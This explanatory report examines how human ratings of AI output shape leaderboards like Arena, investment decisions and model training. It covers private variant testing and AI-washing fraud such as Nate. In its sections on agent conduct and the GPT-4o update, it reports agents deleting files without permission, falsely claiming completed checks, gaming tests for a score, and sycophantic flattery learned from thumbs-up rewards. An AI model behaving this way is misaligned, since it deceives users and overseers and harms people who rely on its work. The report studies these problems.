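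Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles, which showed that Meta's experimental version of Maverick consistently gave longer and more engaging answers than the public version. Arena said the experimental version appeared to have been optimised for human approval. Arena also tightened its rules. When it tested the public version, the model came 32nd.

The votes for the experimental version fairly measured what voters liked, but the ranking misled anyone who used it to choose a model because they could only get a different version.

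### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta also tested variants other than the experimental Maverick on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million battles and found 27 private Meta variants on Arena in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release. Another 16 were on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had 10 private variants between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Developers could see how each variant scored and did not have to publish the results. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this.

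Testing many variants raises the best score even if the variants are all equally good. Each measured score is the model's actual score plus a random error, so a developer who publishes the highest score tends to publish one with a large positive error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score among 27 equally good variants is on average about two standard errors too high.

To convert this to points, suppose each variant receives *n* votes in battles against equally strong opponents whose scores are already known. Its win rate then has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√*n* points.

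| Votes per variant | Standard error, in points | Average overstatement for the best of 27 | Apparent win rate against an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 22 | 53.2% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 | 51.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 | 51.0% |

Even 22 points would not explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd, which came from a real difference in the answers, but it could move a model several places where scores are close. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

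Some of this luck remains even without private testing. The model at the top of a ranking has usually been lucky as well as able, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the winner's curse. In 12 of the 14 benchmarks the study examined, more than one model belonged in the leading group.

Developers also gain data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. The shares differed partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models had only 47.

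To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained copies of a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts with answers judged by an LLM, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. A developer with more Arena data could therefore climb the ranking without making its model much better at other tasks.

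### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The first figure is plausible if the variants are equally good, since the highest of 50 scores would then be on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points at 3,000 votes. New votes do also reduce the error. If a variant's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 9,000 would reduce the error to about 2 points.

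Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their two figures are inconsistent. One is about 100 points from 10 variants, and the other is about 50 points from 20. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the researchers made the simulated variants differ. It also correctly notes that the 17-point gap between the two identical copies is noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. But a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

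The researchers' stronger argument is that real variants differ in quality. According to The Decoder, they consider it unrealistic to assume otherwise. If variants do differ, the best one has a real advantage that new votes won't remove and that a rival with only one attempt can't match. LMArena accepts that testing helps developers find their best models and says this benefits everyone. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants what Arena's voters want. For other buyers, the problem is that picking the best of 27 by vote favours whatever voters overrate. It is a mild form of the best-of-*n* selection that Gao and colleagues studied, with voters in place of the reward model.

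LMArena and the researchers disagree less about open models' share of the data than their exchange suggests. LMArena says that open models account for 40.9% of its battles and accuses the researchers of claiming 8.8%. Their lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the models they class as open-weight brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena also says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that ArenaHard has no human votes and so can't show a gain on Arena itself.

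The researchers wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per developer. LMArena's September 2025 policy did neither. Developers can still test several variants anonymously, receive the scores privately and withdraw any of the variants. If they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Every model on the ranking must be available to the public, and Arena keeps a public list of retired models.

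These rules deal with lucky scores and a repeat of the Maverick episode but leave most of the unequal access in place. High-scoring models still appear more often, and Arena still gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

### Predicting the votes

A new model needs at least 1,000 votes for a stable score, and these can take days to arrive. Since 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also published AutoEval scores, which come from a reward model trained on millions of past votes. Arena says that this gives a ranking in under an hour. It works in four steps:

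1. Arena takes real prompts and pairs of answers from recent battles.
2. The new model writes an answer to replace one answer in each pair.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a partial vote, such as 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other.
4. Arena adds these votes to people's votes on other models and fits the scores as usual.

In its own test, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026, then used it to rank models released later. This ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the eventual ranking by people. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval agreed with people about which was better in over 90% of pairs, and beyond 15 points it always agreed. This is very accurate, since people prefer the better model in only 51.4% of battles when the gap is 10 points.

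AutoEval is faster than voting and lets Arena choose which prompts to test. But it predicts what voters would choose, so it measures the same kind of quality as voting and will tend to repeat voters' mistakes. Arena also suggests using it to pick the most promising models from a large pool before people vote on them. Screening hundreds of variants this way risks overoptimisation, although the later votes would expose any error that voters don't share.

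Arena launched a factuality ranking two weeks before AutoEval. It ranks models by the accuracy of their answers as well as by voter preference, so a persuasive but false answer can count against a model even if voters liked the answer.

### Ranking what agents do

Voters see an answer but may not see how the model produced it. This matters more when the model is an agent that edits files or runs programs. Suppose the spreadsheet assistant writes "I have checked all the totals" without having checked any. A customer comparing two workbooks would probably count that sentence in the assistant's favour.

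In June 2026 Arena began to rank agents by what happens in real working sessions. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combines several signals, including whether the agent completed the task, whether the user praised it or complained, and how well the agent followed corrections. On 22 November 2026, after more than a million sessions across 69 models, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was slightly ahead on task completion alone, and its median cost per task was $8.38, compared with $33.11 for Fable.

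On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which ranks agents by their conduct. It compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, using three signals: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. The original ranking didn't measure this conduct, which a vote on the finished work could easily miss.

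Other tests of conduct give similar results for Claude but not for Grok. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gave Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of cheating and Grok 78%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the start-up Gray Swan on how often agents exploit loopholes to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

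The results may differ because CheatBench and Gray Swan test for shortcuts that raise a score, while Arena covers whatever jobs its users bring, many of which may offer no such shortcut. A company that wants an agent to write code until it passes a set of tests should therefore give more weight to the cheating rates. If the agent will work in employees' files, Arena's record of unauthorised actions is more relevant.

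## How do judgements of AI output reach investors?

Investors also use Arena's ranking to compare models. Tunguz, a venture investor, used Arena scores to chart the gap between open and closed models from 2023 to 2026. Investors get other evidence from demonstrations, trials, published test results, customers and hired reviewers. In most of these cases, someone other than the investor chooses which outputs to show.

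| Evidence | Who chose the outputs | What the investor can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The company | How often the product fails, and whether people are helping it |
| Personal trial | The investor, within the access the company allows | How the product made the output, and whether ordinary users get the same service |
| Leaderboard position | Voters wrote the prompts, but the developer chose which version to enter | How many versions the developer tried, and which errors voters missed |
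| Expert win rate quoted at launch | The test's designers chose the tasks, and the developer chose which results to quote | Most individual verdicts, and any results the developer left out |
| Customer references | The company, by choosing the customers | What unhappy and former customers think |
| Hired technical reviewer | The reviewer, within the access the company allows | Anything in records that the company withholds |

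A company can make a weak product look strong, without anyone lying, by selecting which demonstrations and customers investors see. If a product succeeds on one attempt in five, a company that records ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one good demonstration. A start-up could lose 90 of its 100 customers and still find three who would praise it. The customer who hired staff because of the £32 million figure might be one of those three.

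Launch figures have a similar weakness. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on a model that is no better than its predecessor, and each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Real tests overlap, so the chance is probably lower, but an investor can't estimate it without knowing how many tests the developer ran.

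A personal trial is most useful when the investor already knows the answer. The investor who watched the assistant build the veterinary workbook could have asked it for the size of a market he knew well and compared its total with the one he knew. A hired expert could test the assistant more thoroughly. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Mercor charges AI developers $60 to $200 an hour for experts to grade outputs. At the top rate, 100 hours of testing would cost $20,000, or 0.5% of a $4 million investment. For an investment of that size, access to the product and its records is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the expert's fee.

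### Nate

Nate was a New York start-up that promised its shopping app could complete purchases on any retail website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did the work. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, sued him, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. *The First Real Test*, a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty and that both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026. The account below therefore consists of allegations.

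According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere placed virtually all early orders by hand. Before one venture fund, "Investor A" in the complaint, invested, Saniger arranged for one of the fund's employees to make a purchase through the app, which appeared to work. When the employee asked how often a human had to get involved "today", Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, assuming Nate's users represented the whole world, and more than 99% of the time for its target customers.

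The fund invested $4 million in April 2020 and another $5.4 million in 2021. In June 2021 a Nate employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

The employee had asked the right question but had only Saniger's answer to rely on. The test purchase added almost no evidence about whether AI was completing the orders. Suppose the AI that Saniger described would complete 95% of orders and a contractor would complete 98%. An investor who thought the two equally likely beforehand should put the chance of AI at 49% after a successful order.

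The SEC also alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff would promptly complete any orders those people placed later. Investors who tried the app by themselves would therefore not have seen the service that an ordinary customer got.

A better test would have used a task that software does much faster than people. Saniger told another fund that an order took 10 seconds on average, but according to the complaint, manual processing took substantially longer. Suppose a manual order takes two minutes and 50 contractors are on duty. If investors placed 300 orders at once from accounts that Nate didn't recognise, the contractors would need about 12 minutes, while software that handled the orders in parallel could finish in seconds. This test would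 have been difficult to run before the app's public launch in July 2020, but investors in the 2021 round could have run it.

Company records would also have exposed the problem. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told people the data was a trade secret. An investor could have refused to pay until an outside engineer had seen the dashboard and the order logs behind it. An investor who read the accounts might also have asked why an automated service needed hundreds of contractors in a call centre.

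In June 2022 an article in The Information, a technology news site, cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company, which had raised more than $42 million, failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

### Other false claims

Nate is the best-documented case of what regulators call AI washing (false or exaggerated claims about the use of AI). Quinn Emanuel's review covers several others. The table also includes Nikola, a vehicle maker with no AI product, because its video shows how a demonstration can mislead.

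| Company and year of SEC action | What it claimed | What the SEC alleged | A check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola, 2021 | A promotional video showed a prototype apparently driving down a road | The prototype was rolling down a slope | Watch it drive on a level road |
| Delphia and Global Predictions, 2024 | AI predicted promising companies and trends, or produced expert forecasts | The firms did not have the AI capabilities they advertised | Ask for dated forecasts, with the model and data behind each |
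| Kubient, 2024 | Its software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and stopped far more advertising fraud than rival products | It had not analysed any actual data | Ask for the input files and run the software again on a customer's data |

Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers, so they made these claims to clients, not to investors in their own businesses. They paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Kubient made its claims in documents for its initial public offering. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

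These cases don't show how often investors see something other than the real product, because regulators find only some of the false claims. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of AI-related shareholder class actions that rose from 7 in 2023 to 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. But a lawsuit doesn't prove that a claim was false, and more companies were making claims about AI by then.

Investors can also misjudge an honest company. Watching the spreadsheet assistant run without human help would have shown that the product was real, but not that its total was wrong.

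### Human judgement as an investment

Investors also fund companies that sell human judgement. These include Arena, whose valuation rose about fivefold in 17 months, and the suppliers of expert annotators.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue, latest figure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | None |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December 2025) |
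| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (June 2026) |

PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) attributes the first valuation to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Bort (2026) reported the January round for TechCrunch in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* relays TechCrunch's report of the third valuation.

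The January valuation was about 57 times annualised revenue, and the October one was 31 times the June figure. Annualised revenue is a poor guide to Arena's future income because its customers pay for what they use. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that the income is not recurring like a subscription.

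Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025. It gives developers and other companies a detailed analysis of how Arena's users judge their models. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that the service also includes samples of the underlying feedback. The price depends on the number of battles. Voters use the models for free but are not paid, so Arena's costs are much lower than those of companies that hire experts by the hour. Angelopoulos says that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI.

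### When the ranked companies pay

In its January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. It therefore has a financial reason to please three companies whose models appear in its public ranking.

TechCrunch's podcast description, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, goes further and calls the ranked companies Arena's backers. The investors named in the January and October rounds are mostly venture funds, and none is a leading AI developer. However, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor* reports that Kaggle, Google's data-science site, supported Arena before it became a company. The present conflict of interest comes mainly from customers' fees.

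Arena argues that its business depends on staying neutral. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* sets out the reasoning. The paid service uses the same voting system as the public ranking, and only anonymous votes count towards official scores. If developers could buy a higher place in the ranking, neither it nor the paid results would be worth much to them. In October 2026 Arena presented itself as the neutral third party that the world needs to check whether AI is safe in real use.

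This is a strong reason not to sell places in the ranking, but a weaker safeguard against rules that help large customers without changing any votes, such as rules on private testing and how often each model appears. Developers who pay also get more data on what voters like, which can help them raise their next model's score.

Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* reports that Arena has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. If Arena published what each ranked company pays and how many versions it tests, outsiders could look for a link between payment and rank. Without that information, the fees justify scrutiny but don't show that anyone has bought a better score.

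### Bets on the ranking

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, let them bet directly on Arena's ranking. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* describes one such contract, in which the winner is the company in first place on Arena. If two models tie even on their exact scores, alphabetical order decides, so Google would beat xAI.

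A similar contract for January 2026 attracted $29.0 million in trading, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*. Of this, $7.5 million was on whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops models, would come first, which it didn't. Trading volume includes bets against a company as well as for it, so the large sum doesn't mean that many people expected Meituan to win.

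DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* reported that Polymarket's prices in November 2026 implied a 97.25% chance that Google would lead Arena's rankings at the end of the month. The contract is nominally about which company has the best model, but traders are forecasting Arena's scores, which reflect any mistakes voters make.

Traders can also profit without judging any outputs. Raab (2025) describes a day trader, Foster McCoy, who made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against GPT-5's success. He had noticed that other people were misreading a ranking site.

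Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* argues that these contracts make rankings more valuable to manipulate, especially when the result is close and the false activity only has to last until the market settles. If roughly a thousand votes can change Arena's ranking, as simulations suggested, $29 million in bets could give someone a motive to rig it.

### Do rankings affect funding?

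TechCrunch's podcast description says Arena influences funding, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch models. This suggests that rankings may matter to investors, but neither source measures an effect on funding or share prices.

Any effect of a ranking on share prices would be difficult to measure because a company usually reaches the top when it releases a new model. If its share price rises that week, investors may be reacting to the model itself, the reviews or the sales forecast. The best test would use a change in rank without a new product. For example, Arena's style correction in August 2024 lowered GPT-4o mini's rank overnight without changing the model, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Meta was publicly traded when Maverick's public version ranked 32nd, but its share price depended far more on its advertising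 business.

Almost no published research measures how accurately investors judge AI outputs. Gompers and colleagues' survey recorded what venture capitalists said they valued, not whether they were right about a product. Investment returns don't show how accurate investors' judgements were either, because returns also depend on whether the product later improves and whether a competitor charges less.

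Researchers could test investors' judgement with methods they already use on other evaluators. They could show investors outputs with known errors, give them the time and access they would have before a real investment, and calculate the investors' false positive rate. They could then give investors a hired expert or access to company records to see which helps more.

### Funding as a form of selection

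Funding may reward impressive output much as training does. No study appears to have tested this, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

Suppose 40 of 100 start-ups focus on making their outputs look good and the other 60 on making them correct. Investors like polished demonstrations and fund 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. That gives 12 companies from each, so the share that focus on appearance rises from 40% to 50%. At the same funding rates, it rises to 60% after a second round and 69% after a third. Each round multiplies the ratio of the first group to the second by 1.5, much as reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of an output that scores well. Founders can speed up the change by copying the demonstrations that attracted money.

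But unlike a reward model, investors have reasons to correct their mistakes. They lose money when a product fails, and in later rounds they can look at sales and renewals. If the companies with correct outputs keep more customers, second-round investors might fund 30% of them and 20% of the others. The share of funded companies that concentrate on appearance would then fall back to 40%. Many venture capitalists also care more about the founders than the product, which would weaken the effect of a good demonstration from the start.

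The correction works only if customers notice the fault and act on it. Nate's customers could get their purchases whether a contractor or an AI placed the order, so investors could not have learned which one did the work even from honest sales figures.

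## What do customers' ratings and choices show, and how do they return to training?

Most customers, unlike Nate's, have reason to care about the quality of an AI's output, and a product can record how they react to it. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, but most other signals are by-products of ordinary use that the developer has to interpret.

| Signal | What it measures most directly | What can mislead the developer |
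|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | How a user felt about one answer, usually soon after reading it | It covers only people who choose to click, often before they know whether the answer was right |
| Accepted suggestion | Whether an output looked good enough to try | The user may delete it a minute later |
| Edits | How much of an output the user kept | People don't correct faults they haven't seen |
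| Follow-up message | Whether the user complained or asked for a correction | Some dissatisfied people just leave |
| Continued use or renewal | Whether the product seemed worth its price | Habit, enjoyment and long contracts also keep people |
| Cancellation | That the customer no longer wanted to pay | The cause may be the price, or a job that ended |
| Company pilot | Whether a team did better with the product | The result depends on what the company counts |

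Later signals usually rest on better evidence, but they are harder to trace to a particular output. If a customer cancels after 500 answers, three of which were wrong, the cancellation doesn't show which three. A developer who lowered the reward for all 500 would mostly be discouraging good answers.

### Faults that use reveals and faults it doesn't

Using an output exposes some of its faults, such as when a program crashes or a client can't understand a translated letter. Other faults stay hidden even from someone who relies on the output for years. Economists call products with this problem credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust. They include much medical and legal advice.

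Suppose 90% of people with a minor complaint recover within a week whatever they do, and good advice raises this to 95%. A user starts out thinking that a chatbot's advice is equally likely to be good or useless. If she recovers within a week, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it was good from 50% to only 51%. Legal errors can stay hidden for longer. If one contract in 50 ever leads to a dispute over a particular clause, 49 of every 50 customers with a defective version of that clause will never find out that it is defective.

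A developer can sometimes detect that one piece of advice works better than another when its users can't. If it gave the good advice to 580 people and the useless advice to another 580, it would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference in recovery. But it would need to find out who recovered, and thumbs-up ratings don't record that.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

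Programming should be among the easier kinds of work for users to judge, since code either runs or fails and programmers know roughly how long their work takes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether experienced programmers could tell if AI was saving them time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

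The participants listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They earned $150 an hour and usually recorded their screens. The researchers measured the effect of AI as:

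*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative *S* means AI saved time. The participants predicted an *S* of −24% beforehand and estimated −20% afterwards, but the measured value was +19%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

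The participants were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made. One likely reason is that each person did each task only once, so nobody saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

The screen recordings suggest another reason. With AI, people spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. A company that sold such a tool could therefore see satisfied, loyal customers while the tool was slowing them down. The customers might be getting something they value, but not the time saving they reported.

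The slowdown itself may not apply elsewhere, because the participants knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. Its size is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) later wrote that it had considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than that AI slows programmers down.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 people, 10 of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning participants (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals included zero.

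METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

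METR thinks that the missing tasks make AI look less useful than it is, and that programmers probably did save time by early 2026. This is plausible, although the people who held back tasks relied on the kind of expectation that misled participants in the first trial. Still, some of the expected savings are too large to dismiss for that reason. One participant avoided submitting jobs they expected to take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

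People give much higher figures when asked directly. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two studies involved different people, and value isn't the same as speed, so both could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, which METR thinks may be because they knew how inaccurate people's earlier estimates had been.

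### More code, but few more releases

A company could count what its staff produce instead of relying on their impressions, but the result depends heavily on what it counts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three kinds of tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

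| What the researchers counted | Amount after adoption, where 1 means no change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for people to use) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling figures with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight and both start at 1, the output of one stage is:

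*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and more code can't raise it further unless people also do more reviewing. The equal weights are only an illustration, and some agents also help with later stages, but there would still be a limit with other weights.

More releases don't necessarily mean more use either. The researchers looked at four sites that distribute software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Releases of new apps had increased overall since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four sites. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. These apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't show which.

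People chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps as a busy project was starting, so the comparison isn't a randomised trial. The researchers found no sign of such timing in adopters' earlier activity, and as a check they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They had no direct measure of software quality, and their data mostly leave out programs that companies write for their own use.

Large increases in code are also compatible with the slowdown found in METR's first trial, by Becker and colleagues. When participants could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take, but they took longer to finish.

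If a company runs a pilot to choose a model and asks staff whether they feel faster, it may repeat the mistake of METR's participants. If it counts commits, it may buy a tool that leaves reviewers with a backlog. Measuring finished work is better but slow. METR's 246 tasks gave an interval of about 18 percentage points either side of the estimate, and halving this would take nearly 1,000 tasks, or around 2,000 hours of work. A firm with 20 programmers can't easily spare that much time, so its choice of model will probably rest partly on impressions.

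### Advice that people like

Users have even less evidence for judging an answer when they ask for personal advice, since no test can show who was right in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first reports that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

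The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

| Experiment | How far participants felt in the right, sycophantic against critical reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
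|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the tone of the reply varied | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. Neither a friendlier tone nor labelling the reply as human-written significantly changed these effects, so telling users they are talking to an AI probably won't protect them.

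People nevertheless thought the sycophantic advice was better. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants rated its quality 9% higher in both the live chats and the imagined disputes run by then. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The signals a product normally collects would therefore have favoured the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

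The study is a limited measure of harm. It recorded what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. It compared flattering advice with critical advice, so it can't show how much flattery made people more stubborn and how much criticism made them more willing to give way. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their quarrel. These limits don't affect the ratings, which show that people can prefer an adviser for supporting them even when most observers think they are wrong.

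### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already seen training on such ratings produce harmful behaviour. On 24 April 2025 it began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

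A simple calculation shows how this can happen. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a candid one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs reward has weight *w* and the main reward has the rest, the flattering reply's advantage is:

0.5*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.8*w* − 0.3

When the weight *w* is 0.2, flattery scores 0.14 less than candour, so training discourages it. At 0.5, flattery scores 0.10 more. The two score equally at 0.375, and above that training amplifies flattery's advantage as it would any other gap in reward. A developer could raise the weight several times without trouble, then make training favour flattery with one more small increase.

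OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. Results on the prepared tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this added little independent evidence because the new reward was based on the same kind of feedback. If people like being flattered, a flattering model will do well in both training and the user test.

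Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI acted on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

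OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It made bad behaviour a reason to block a launch and added a test phase for volunteers. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and announce known limitations even for small updates. Finally, it planned to rely more on feedback about users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers whose faults emerge later, but people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wanted to return to the sycophantic model, so a model could still score well on long-term satisfaction by continuing to flatter users.

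Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts doubted a quick fix would work. They saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem, and thought that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how developers train models. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward. The new reward likely contributed to the sycophancy, but how much is unknown.

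### Training on accepted suggestions

Thumbs data is only one way customers' behaviour returns to training. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to these suggestions. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects far more judgements than it could pay people to make.

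The model has to learn when to stay silent as well as what to suggest, because a wrong suggestion is distracting. Suppose Cursor wants suggestions only when they have at least a 25% chance of acceptance. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

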